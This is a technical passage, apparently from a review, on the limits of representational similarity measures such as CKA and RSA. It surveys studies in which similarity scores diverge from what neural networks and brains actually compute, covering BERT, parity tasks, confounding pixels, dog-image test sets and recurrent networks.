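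Cloos and colleagues also tested how high a similarity score can go when the data lack information that a task requires. They started from random noise and gradually adjusted it to make it more similar to neural recordings, checking along the way what a linear classifier could decode from it. One set of recordings came from the frontal eye field of monkeys that had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The synthetic data reached a CKA near 1 while the classifier still identified the cue less accurately from them than from the real recordings.

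No single score was a safe threshold. For similar recordings from prefrontal cortex, the score at which the synthetic data contained 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. Synthetic data of this kind show what is possible at a given score, but not whether trained networks put information they need in small-variance components.

### Deleting components from BERT

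Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, studied the 768-unit last layer of BERT base, a trained language model. They removed the layer's principal components one by one, starting with the lowest-variance component. At each stage they measured the distance between the original and reduced representations, and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. With all components present, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for chance.

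A distance counted as large enough to notice if it exceeded the distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. The table gives the point at which deletion produced a distance above this baseline.

| Measure | Components deleted | Components left | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

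The representation could lose more than half of the probe's advantage over chance before its CKA distance from the original exceeded the distance produced by changing the seed. Changing the seed has little effect on probing accuracy, so the same CKA distance can accompany anything from almost no loss of accuracy to a 17-point loss.

The algebra explains why CKA changes so slowly. The CKA between a representation and its reduced version is

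$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i^2}},$$

which is the square root of the score that replacing the same components with noise would give. In the 100-component example, deleting the 90 smallest components leaves CKA at about 0.97.

PWCCA detects deletion earliest, but it is also very sensitive to the random seed. It measures a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Measures that give more weight to small-variance directions detect information that CKA doesn't, but they also detect differences that have little effect on the probe. Procrustes lies between CKA and PWCCA. When Ding and colleagues varied the seed and the number of deleted components together, differences in CKA again tracked differences in probe accuracy less closely than PWCCA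 and Procrustes did.

The test measures decodable information rather than BERT's own output, since these models had not been trained to classify reviews. It also deletes components artificially. A network that depends on a small-variance direction to produce its own outputs would be stronger evidence.

### Features that networks compute equally well but represent unequally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks that took a list of binary inputs and had two separate yes-or-no outputs. The easy output was the value of one input, and the hard output was the parity of four others (whether their sum was odd). The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, and the networks learned to compute both perfectly, even on examples not seen in training.

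The analysis focused on the last hidden layer, which had 64 units and fed directly into the two outputs. Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the layer represented a feature by using linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value and recording the share of variance explained. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and parity for about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*.

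The tenfold difference in variance between the easy feature and parity is only about a threefold difference in the size of the activations, so the readout can compensate with output weights about three times larger. But variances enter CKA squared, so a match between two networks on the easy feature counts about a hundred times as much as a match on parity.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the small-variance direction controlled the output. They estimated how the layer's activations differed between inputs with odd and even parity, then added multiples of that difference to the activations. This could reverse the network's parity answer on every input, and it changed answers about the easy feature only when the added vector was extremely large. The same procedure worked for the easy feature but needed a larger change.

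With only its two largest principal components kept, one network still classified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on parity, and parity accuracy stayed at chance until at least four components were kept. When the largest components were removed first, the easy output failed sooner. Training on more easy features moved parity to a smaller component, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four.

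#### Where the difference comes from

Part of the gap in variance comes from the order in which the networks learned the features. They learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning parity. Training on parity first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance than parity.

The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods require different intermediate activations, so Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four parity inputs. This closed the gap only in networks that had learned parity first. The 5% figure therefore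 understates how much of the layer is involved in computing parity, but the correction does not remove the imbalance under ordinary simultaneous training.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In Transformers that reported several features one after another, those reported earlier generally took up more variance near the output.

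The feature that is easier to learn is not always represented more strongly. Some image classifiers (ResNets) represented shape more strongly than colour, the easier feature, when each picture contained a single object, but colour more strongly when two irrelevant objects were added. These were small networks on artificial tasks, so the tenfold ratio may not apply to large models. The experiments do show that a feature's variance can differ greatly from its importance to the output.

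### The effect on RSA

The imbalance can make RSA rank networks by their easy features. The 2025 follow-up compared networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very different from the hard-only networks but very similar to the easy-only networks, even though an easy-only network cannot do half of what a two-feature network does. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, had already reported this pattern and also found that easy features give more consistent representations across training runs.

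A larger comparison used five networks for every pairing of five kinds of feature, from a single input up to parity. Two networks that both computed parity on two groups of inputs had a lower RSA score with each other than each had with a network that computed only simple linear features. If RSA tracked function, networks with the same two tasks would score highest with one another. The results were much the same with cosine or Euclidean distances, and with Pearson or Spearman correlation, so changing these settings does not solve the problem.

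The comparison also complicates the use of a noise ceiling, the score between two brains that researchers often treat as the best a model could achieve. The networks trained on easy features couldn't do the hard tasks, but they matched the networks trained on hard features better than those networks matched one another. By analogy, a model could reach the ceiling for a brain region without computing everything the region does. Whether brains have the same imbalance is unknown, and Lampinen, Chan and Hermann note that brains probably learn by different rules and face other constraints, such as the need to save energy.

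The 2025 follow-up also describes an extreme case in which the arrangement of activations reveals almost nothing about the computation. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step turns one encrypted state into another, and decrypting any of them gives the corresponding state of the ordinary computation. A system could therefore use a feature at every step even though no simple decoder could find it in any state, in either large or small components. This proves that a computation need not produce a readable geometry, but it isn't evidence that trained networks work this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and similar inefficiency may push both brains and networks towards simpler formats.

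### Whether a limited readout can use small directions

The main argument for weighting directions by variance also rests on practical limits. A downstream brain region or network layer may be noisy or unable to use very large weights, and either limit makes directions with more variance easier to use. Harvey and colleagues model a readout as $Xw + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise, and interpret the penalty on $w$ as the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses.

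In the four-input example, suppose noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the readout's output, and the readout gives its chosen unit a weight of 1. Reading the sign of a almost never produces an error, because a is ±10. Reading the sign of b produces an error 16% of the time. Raising the weight on b to 10 makes it as reliable as a, but makes a penalty on squared weights 100 times as large. If the noise is in the activations instead, larger weights amplify it along with the signal, so the error rate stays at 16%.

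This is a good reason to expect systems under such limits not to carry important information in small-variance directions. But the outputs can still disagree if the readouts depend on those directions. When the noise in every unit has a standard deviation of 1, X still answers according to b and Y according to c 84% of the time, and their expected agreement is still one half.

Artificial networks usually run without noise, and the parity networks readily used a feature with a twentieth of the variance. The closest test of noise is dropout, which switches off random units during training. With the Adam optimiser, moderate dropout left parity with slightly more variance than the easy feature by the end of training. With plain gradient descent, the easy feature still had more variance, as it did in Transformers trained on sequence tasks with dropout. Noise during training can therefore make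 a feature's variance better reflect its importance, but not reliably.

Variance is a better guide to what a newly trained decoder will use than to what the original network's readout uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the networks' final representations to predict a label that the easy feature and parity predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature, which had the larger variance. This supports using CKA to describe what a new decoder with a penalty on its weights would tend to extract. The original readout has already learned weights for its own task, and these can be large where the variance is small. However, a small change is enough to reverse a parity answer, which suggests that low-variance directions may be more vulnerable to disturbance.

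### Looking beyond the largest components

One check is to remove the largest principal components and recompute the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares 25 small language models with brain responses to text, removes these components before RSA to test whether a few dominant directions account for the match. In the four-input example, removing the largest component leaves only b in X and only c in Y, and CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0.

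The score can fall even when the networks behave the same way, because the remaining components may have no effect on the output. In the parity networks, the two outputs are linear functions of 64 units, so at least 62 dimensions of the layer cannot affect them. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance would replace one bias with another. A measure that weights all directions equally would mostly compare dimensions that don't affect the outputs.

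The alternative is to compare only the directions relevant to a chosen task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes correlating the two systems' decision variables, the values a decoder uses to make its choice for each input. In a simulation that added shared variation unrelated to the task, RSA soon levelled off because this variation dominated the task-relevant variation, while the correlation of decision variables continued to reflect the task. If the task is to report b, no linear decoder on Y has a decision variable that varies with b, so the comparison clearly reveals the mismatch. However, the experimenter has to know which task to test, and a comparison based on unit a alone would again find a perfect match.

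## High similarity with different outputs: the choice of test inputs

Two networks can use different features and still have the same geometry if those features vary together across the test inputs. Suppose networks R and G each have a single unit. R's unit responds to how round an object is, and G's responds to how glossy it is.

| Object | R (roundness) | G (gloss) |
|---|---|---|
| balloon | 1 | 1 |
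| light bulb | 1 | 1 |
| dog | −1 | −1 |
| sheep | −1 | −1 |
| tennis ball | 1 | −1 |
| kitchen knife | −1 | 1 |

The networks' activations are identical on the first four objects, so CKA is 1. If each network answers "yes" when its unit is positive, their answers also agree. Adding the tennis ball and the knife lowers CKA to 0.11, and the networks give opposite answers on these two objects. The score of 1 was correct for the first four objects, but it would be a mistake to assume that it holds for others. That assumption is the fourth premise of the argument from geometry to behaviour.

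CKA can stay high when only a few objects in a large test set reveal a difference. With one tennis ball and one knife among 98 objects of the first kind, CKA is still 0.92.

### One pixel per category

With more than two categories, a feature that identifies the category can reproduce another network's geometry only if the distances between categories also match. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a feature that meets both conditions a second-order confound.

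The first demonstration uses 100 points in a plane, grouped into two clusters, and two systems that transform the points in known ways. One system's inner products follow an RBF kernel, so they depend on the distance between two points. The other system's inner products depend only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. With clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are far apart and also at a wide angle, so the two tables of inner products correlate strongly. With centres at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed.

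The second demonstration uses real image classifiers:

1. Dujmović and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the ten categories in its last convolutional layer.
2. They searched for ten pixel positions, one per category, whose distances from one another in the image followed the same pattern. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances had to exceed 0.9.
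3. They altered every image by adding a single pixel at its category's position, and trained another VGG-16 on the altered images.
4. They trained two more networks on images whose pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the original network's distances.

All three pixel-trained networks classified images with the pixel perfectly but were near chance on images without it, so they relied on the pixel. The original network was equally accurate on both kinds of image, so it ignored the pixel.

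On altered images, the network trained with matching pixel positions had about as high an RSA score with the original network as two normally trained networks had with each other. The scores for uncorrelated and negatively correlated positions were much lower. On unaltered images, all three scores were low.

The low scores are as informative as the high one, because all three pixel-trained networks classified altered images correctly using the same kind of feature, yet only one scored as highly similar to the original network. The scores differed because of where the experimenters had put the pixels. Dujmović and colleagues computed these scores on only the five images per category with the most typical activations, so the scores mainly compare how the categories are arranged.

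### The same test against visual cortex

Researchers often use RSA to compare neural networks with the brain. Dujmović and colleagues quote Kriegeskorte's conclusion in a 2015 review that networks trained to recognise objects learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in human and monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT). To test that inference, they used existing recordings from the IT of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. They added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image and chose the positions to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' neural responses.

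They trained networks from scratch on the patched images, so that features from earlier training could not explain a match. The accuracy of these networks was around chance without the patch. On patched images, their RSA score with macaque IT equalled that of a network trained on ImageNet and then on the original images. The score again fell significantly when the patch positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the neural distances.

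The monkeys had seen the images without patches, so RSA compared responses to slightly different pictures. The experimenters also used the neural data to choose the patch positions, whereas a natural confound would have to match those data by chance.

A fourth study removed the second objection. It used human IT responses to 92 images in six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand according to the category hierarchy, without using the brain data. They put pixels for animate categories closer to one another than to those for inanimate categories, and put pixels for faces close together. Across five such arrangements, the networks matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did. Random positions gave a significantly lower score.

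Many features could follow that hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles a ship in shape, texture and probably colour, so a system that uses texture could have much the same geometry as one that uses shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are both possible and probable. Their results support the first claim more firmly than the second, since they acknowledge that they have not found such a confound in existing datasets or shown that one explains any published match.

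A defender of RSA could reply that a representation consists only of relations between inputs, so a pixel-reading network and IT do represent the categories alike. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the similarity would still depend on the chosen images, and that researchers usually want to know whether a system recognises objects by shape or by reflectance. That difference matters for predicting behaviour once shape and reflectance are no longer correlated.

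### Early layers inherit the geometry of the images

Some shared structure needs no special stimuli, because every network receives the same images. Consider a layer $h(x) = Wx$ with $p$ units, where the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/p$. The average inner product between two inputs' activations is

$$\mathbb E[h(x)^\top h(x')] = x^\top\,\mathbb E[W^\top W]\,x' = x^\top x',$$

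which is the inner product of the inputs themselves. In a wide layer the actual value is usually close to this average. Two wide random layers therefore have nearly the same Gram matrix, whatever their weights. The debiasing described earlier cannot remove this similarity, because the layers really do share a geometry, which they inherit from the images.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found the same problem in a nine-layer image classifier. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained to memorise random labels for the same images and one left untrained. CKA between the normal network and each of the others was high in the early layers, whether the networks started from the same random weights or different ones. The study used an unbiased estimator of CKA, so having too few images doesn't explain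 the high scores.

The filters in the first two layers, the patterns of weights that each layer applies across the image, looked drastically different in the three networks. That alone is weak evidence of a functional difference, since rotating a layer's activations would also change how its filters look. Davari and colleagues got better evidence by training a linear probe on each early layer to predict the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The probes' test accuracies differed despite the high CKA.

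This is probably a case of the small-variance problem, with shared properties of the images, such as overall brightness, supplying the dominant components.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction. Let $K_0$ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs and $K$ that of a layer. They treat both tables as lists of numbers, predict $K$ from $K_0$ by least squares, and keep what is left over:

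$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}.$$

They do the same for the other network. The subtraction can create negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so they remove any that appear before computing CKA from the two adjusted tables. For RSA, they adjust the distances instead and compare them using Spearman correlation. The adjusted scores are still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

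If one skips the eigenvalue step and centres all three tables, the adjusted CKA is a partial correlation:

$$\frac{c_{XY} - c_{X0}\,c_{Y0}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{X0}^2)(1-c_{Y0}^2)}},$$

where $c_{XY}$ is the ordinary CKA between the two layers, and $c_{X0}$ and $c_{Y0}$ are their CKAs with the inputs. Suppose both layers have a CKA of 0.95 with the inputs. A CKA of 0.90 between the layers then becomes roughly 0, 0.95 becomes 0.49, and 0.98 becomes 0.79. The adjustment spreads out scores that were crowded together near 1.

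Cui and colleagues illustrate the effect with the first layer of ResNet-18. Two networks randomised with heavy noise had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. After adjustment, the randomised pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair scored higher, as expected, at 0.72. They used only 20 images, so small-sample bias may also have raised the original scores.

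They ran several larger tests:

| Test | CKA | Adjusted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs of trained networks that scored above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of cases that separated neighbouring noise levels across 19 kinds of altered image | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity between training domains, images | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| The same, for text in four languages | −0.231 | 0.717 |
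| Rank correlation with differences in accuracy on altered images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

RSA improved too in the first two tests, from 0.02 to 0.25 and from 0.16 to 0.23.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected the model to change less when the language was closer to English, which made up the largest part of its original training data. Adjusted CKA matched the expected order, but ordinary CKA did not. This is only indirect evidence about behaviour, because the test compared CKA with an expectation about training and did not use the models' outputs.

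Only the last row of the table concerns behaviour, and it shows very little improvement. Among 50 networks trained from different random starts, differences in representation on ordinary images still poorly predicted differences in accuracy on altered images.

The correction also assumes that the inputs' similarity adds linearly to the layer's similarity, which is less plausible in deep layers. In the first test, neither version of CKA identified any trained pairs in the last four of eight blocks. Regressing out the previous layer instead of the input helped in deep blocks, but Cui and colleagues point out that this discards information from all the earlier layers. They expect the correction to help little when all the networks see data from a single domain, and advise against it in neuroscience studies where the input similarity is itself of interest.

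The experimenter also has to put the right confound into $K_0$. The single pixels that Dujmović and colleagues added would barely change a table of pixel similarities, because one pixel makes almost no difference to the inner product of two images. The table would also miss much of the category hierarchy, since two images of dogs can have very different pixels.

### Ten digits and one extra loss

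Bertram and colleagues also used test inputs that fell into clear categories, with 50 clean images of each MNIST digit. Some of their classifiers had specialised hidden units but scored no lower on CKA and RSA than ordinary ones. All the networks separated the ten digits almost perfectly, so their representations had at least that much structure in common.

The extra loss acted on the 800 units just before the output layer. It assigned each unit to the digit that activated it most, then made units assigned to the same digit respond more alike across images and those assigned to different digits respond less alike. Procrustes similarity, like CKA and RSA, did not change significantly (0.941, against 0.950 for ordinary networks).

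The networks distributed their computation differently. Bertram and colleagues estimated each unit's contribution to a digit's output by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to that unit. The entropy of these contributions fell from 5.92 to 5.76, roughly as if each digit relied equally on 316 units instead of 372. The overlap between different digits' contribution patterns also fell, from 0.463 to 0.407. Measures that ignore rotations cannot detect such a change. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that nobody intended CKA, RSA or Procrustes to show that two networks share circuits.

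The specialised networks' lower accuracy on heavily blurred digits is weaker evidence of a difference, because it was averaged over three levels of blur and was not significant at any one level. At a milder blur, the two groups were nearly equally accurate (87.3% for specialised and 87.0% for ordinary networks). Similarity to an ordinary network also began to fall when the extra loss was much stronger (at five times the weight, CKA was 0.936 and RSA was 0.897). The experiment used one small architecture, and the loss changed several properties of the units at once, so the result is an example of what can happen, not an estimate of how often.

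### Testing on dogs alone

A 2026 contest provided a larger test of how much categories contribute to CKA. The Re-Align workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference challenged participants to find 1,000 images on which a large pool of vision models would have the lowest average CKA. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives.

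The reason follows from splitting the activations into two parts, $X = M + W$. Each row of $M$ is the average activation for that image's category, and $W$ holds the individual deviations from it. The centred Gram matrix is then

$$H(MM^\top + MW^\top + WM^\top + WW^\top)H .$$

When the images come from many distinct categories, the first term dominates. Competent classifiers separate dogs from cars in similar ways, so their CKA is high. If all the images belong to one category, every row of $M$ is the same, so centring removes $M$ and leaves only $HWW^\top H$.

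For example, suppose that half of each network's variance separates two categories of images, and the other half is spread evenly over 20 directions in which the networks have nothing in common. Their CKA is 0.95, but it drops to 0 if all the test images come from one category.

The contest images lacked the coarse distinctions on which the models agreed most, but they still had some category structure because dog breeds are themselves categories. The winning set had an average CKA of about 0.446 over roughly 141 models. This was low partly because the team searched 6,250 pictures for the 1,000 that gave the lowest score, so the result doesn't show how low CKA would be on randomly chosen pictures of dogs.

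The same team also won the opposite contest, finding the 20 models with the most similar representations. Its set of small convolutional networks scored 0.7587, against 0.5557 for the baseline, according to Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* (2026). *Dogs aren’t Cars*, which describes both entries, attributes this similarity to low capacity, because small models have little room for individual differences and rely on the distinctions that any classifier needs. Similar architectures may also have contributed.

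Both contests measured only CKA. They show that using test images from mixed categories can hide large differences in how models arrange similar images, but not that the models label those images differently.

### Choosing inputs that separate the systems

These failures depend on the test inputs, so one reply is to choose better inputs. Dujmović and colleagues' results support this, because RSA similarity between the original network and the pixel-trained ones was low once the pixels were removed. They recommend testing on a wider variety of datasets, running controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, and using "controversial stimuli", inputs designed to make different models give conflicting predictions.

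The dog-breed contest shows that inputs chosen with some models can also separate others. The team selected its images using 25 models. The average CKA on the final set was 0.441 for those models and almost the same for the full pool of about 141. An earlier attempt with 11 models transferred less well, with an average CKA of 0.416 for those models and 0.453 for the full pool. All 11 took images at the same resolution, while the pool included models that used other resolutions. The selection works best when the models used for it represent the range of systems to be compared.

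There is also evidence that these measures can identify the right system under favourable conditions. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes earlier simulations that used data from a known network, without measurement noise. CKA ranked that network highest when it was among the candidates, but when it was absent, CKA did not distinguish well between convolutional networks and Transformers. Brain comparisons are closer to the second case, because no candidate model is the brain itself.

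Choosing inputs that reveal a difference between two systems requires knowledge that a similarity score does not provide. To separate roundness from gloss, an experimenter must first suspect that gloss matters and then find round objects that aren't glossy. Natural images vary in a very large number of features, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully removes unknown confounds from them. Cross-validation doesn't help if the confound is present in every part of the dataset.

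An automatic search can replace some of that knowledge, but it needs access to the systems or to good substitutes for them. For two artificial networks, the experimenter can search for inputs on which their outputs disagree, without using a similarity score. For a brain, the search has to rely on models, so it may miss any feature that the brain uses but all of the models lack.

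## Low similarity with the same outputs

Two networks can give the same answer to every input while their geometry differs almost completely, if most of the variance lies in directions that the readout does not use. In the eight-input version of the earlier example, which has one input for each combination of signs of a, b and c, network X has units a and b. Network Z has the same two units and the same readout, plus a third unit equal to 10 times c, which has a readout weight of zero. The outputs are identical, but linear CKA is 0.01 because the unused unit has 100 times the variance of a. A larger unused unit would bring the score closer to 0.

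Networks with the same outputs can also have low similarity without any unused activity. If a network contains $m$ copies of a unit and divides the unit's outgoing weight among them, its output stays the same, but the variance along that direction grows $m$-fold. Suppose two networks start with the same two uncorrelated units of equal variance, then one gets 100 copies of the first unit and the other gets 100 copies of the second. Their linear CKA is 0.02, although all their canonical correlations are 1. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplication alone can bring the linear CKA of two networks that compute the same function arbitrarily close to zero.

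### Moving part of the data

Davari and colleagues prove a more general result about what happens to CKA when some of the activation vectors move together. Start with centred activations $X$. Choose a subset $S$ containing a share $\rho$ of the inputs and leave its rows where they are. Move every other row a distance $c$ in the same direction $v$, and call the result $X'$. As $c$ grows, linear CKA approaches a fixed value:

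$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,X') = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma_X}.$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the rows in $S$, $\mathbb E\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all the rows of $X$, and $\gamma_X$ is the participation ratio of $X$. Once $c$ is large enough, the shift outweighs everything else in $X'$, which then behaves like a single unit that indicates whether an input belongs to $S$. The limit is the CKA between $X$ and that unit, so it doesn't depend on the direction $v$.

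The first factor compares the number of rows that stay with the number that move, and equals 1 when the two groups are the same size. For a single outlier among 10,000 points, it is 1/9,999, or about 0.0001. (Moving one point away from the rest is equivalent, after centring, to moving the rest away from that point.)

The second factor measures how far the centre of $S$ lies from the overall mean, relative to the typical length of a row. It is near 0 if $S$ is a random half of the data, and about 1 if $S$ is a single point of typical length. The third factor is at least 1 and grows with the number of directions that have substantial variance. With 100 directions of equal variance it is 10, so the limit for a typical outlier among 10,000 points is about 0.001.

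Davari and colleagues expect the product of the second and third factors to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, keeps activations small. That reason is weak, because the second factor is a ratio and shrinking all the activations does not change it. The limit can even be 1 if $X$ already consists of two tight clusters and $S$ is one of them, because the shift then only increases a separation that already dominated the geometry.

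The shift has no effect on the next layer if none of that layer's units has any weight along $v$. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, this means $v^\top W = 0$, so $(x + cv)^\top W = x^\top W$ for any $c$, and all later activations and the output stay the same. A linear output layer with ten labels has ten weight vectors, so such a direction always exists when the layer before it has more than ten units. If the next layer is a wide hidden layer, there may be no such direction, and its weights would then have to change to cancel the shift.

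Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional unit cubes separated by a flat boundary. They then moved one cloud in a random direction and compared the result with the original. The arrangement within each cloud stayed the same, but linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. It crosses 0.2 at a shift of about 11, less than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cloud. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for these clouds. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, except at a very small bandwidth.

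The second test used the last hidden layer of an image classifier, with activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A linear classifier trained on these activations classified about 91% of the images correctly. Davari and colleagues then moved the activations for all images of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and modified activations dropped to 0, while a single linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for one image could also lower CKA drastically, but they had to be moved much farther.

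### Retraining a network to change its CKA

Researchers often plot the CKA between every pair of layers in a network as a grid, called a CKA map, and use it to compare architectures. Davari and colleagues retrained networks to have maps of their choosing while keeping the outputs close to the original ones. Their training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\!\big(M_{ij} - M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\big),$$

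where $L_{\text{distill}}$ penalises differences from the original network's outputs, $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the map. They lowered $\lambda$ whenever validation accuracy fell too far and raised it otherwise.

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 before retraining and after retraining towards three different targets.

| Network and measure | Before | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
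|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 of median | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 of median | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

With linear CKA, the convolutional network lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy whether Davari and colleagues raised or lowered the similarity between its layers. Its average accuracy on corrupted images, originally 66.0%, stayed between 65.5% and 66.0%. They also produced similarity maps that looked like a Christmas tree and a goblin, and the network's accuracy was 85.5% and 85.3% respectively. Making all the layers dissimilar reduced accuracy more for the Transformer and for RBF CKA.

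The training procedure did not specify how the activations should change. In the network whose layers all became similar, a plot of the last hidden layer's first two principal components showed that many points from one class had moved away from the rest in a single direction, much as in the theorem.

The reported figures measure accuracy, not agreement on individual images, though the distillation loss makes large disagreement unlikely. The maps show that relations between layers can differ greatly while accuracy stays almost the same. But each map compares layers within one network, so the maps don't give the CKA between the original network and its retrained versions.

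Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of these transformations may never arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

### A few images that dominate the geometry

Ordinary training can produce a similar effect in large networks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) explains why long runs of consecutive layers in very deep or wide image classifiers have high CKA with one another, forming a bright block on the CKA map. When two such networks started from different random weights, the layers in one network's block had low CKA with those in the other's, but accuracy hardly varied between training runs (94.4% ± 0.075 for a 164-layer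 network on CIFAR-10).

The cause was a small group of images that produced extremely large activations. These images lay orders of magnitude farther out along the first principal component than the median, and this component carried most of the variance in the block. In one training run the dominant images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white image had much less effect, and the second network showed the reverse.

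When the first component carries nearly all the variance in both networks, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two first components. If each component only distinguishes a tenth of the images from the rest, and the two tenths don't overlap, the squared correlation is about 0.01, however similarly the networks arrange the remaining images. The number of dominant images varied; in one batch of 128 images, Nguyen and colleagues counted 14 for a wide network and 2 for a deep one.

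Removing the most dominant 10% of images from the comparison eliminated the block in all three runs of the 164-layer network, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The researchers also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's first component carried more than 20% of its variance. This eliminated the blocks and made networks from different random starts more similar. Accuracy rose slightly, from 94.4% to 94.5% for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. The dominant component was therefore unnecessary for good accuracy, although the penalty may have changed the networks in other ways. The study covered large networks trained on fairly small datasets.

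Some language models have a comparable imbalance. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once a token acquires one of these massive activations, its internal state stays nearly the same across later layers and different inputs.

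This can raise similarity scores as well as lower them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all the tokens of a text gave a cosine similarity of about 1 for almost any pair of words, even random ones. A single early token dominated the average, so the experimenters left out the first position. CKA is less prone to this error, because centring removes anything that is the same for every input. But centring does not remove a contribution that varies with text length, as the first token's share of an average does.

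### Recurrent networks with similar dynamics

A recurrent network updates its internal state with each input, so researchers can compare how the state changes over time as well as its geometry. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks differed in architecture, activation function, size, regularisation and random initialisation, but all reached low error.

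In one task, a network had to remember whether the last pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. A typical network stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable fixed point, a state that persists until a new pulse arrives. Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network's fixed points into a graph showing which states lead to which others, and these graphs were very similar across architectures. But the SVCCA distances between networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters.

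In another task, networks had to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The average canonical correlation between a trained and an untrained network could be higher than between two trained networks with different activation functions. SVCCA was therefore sometimes more sensitive to the activation function than to whether a network could do the task.

The dynamics weren't identical either. In the adding task, the fixed-point graphs still clustered by activation function, and the more complex architectures spread the running total over more dimensions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to exclude networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these made up less than 10% of the networks in the memory task.

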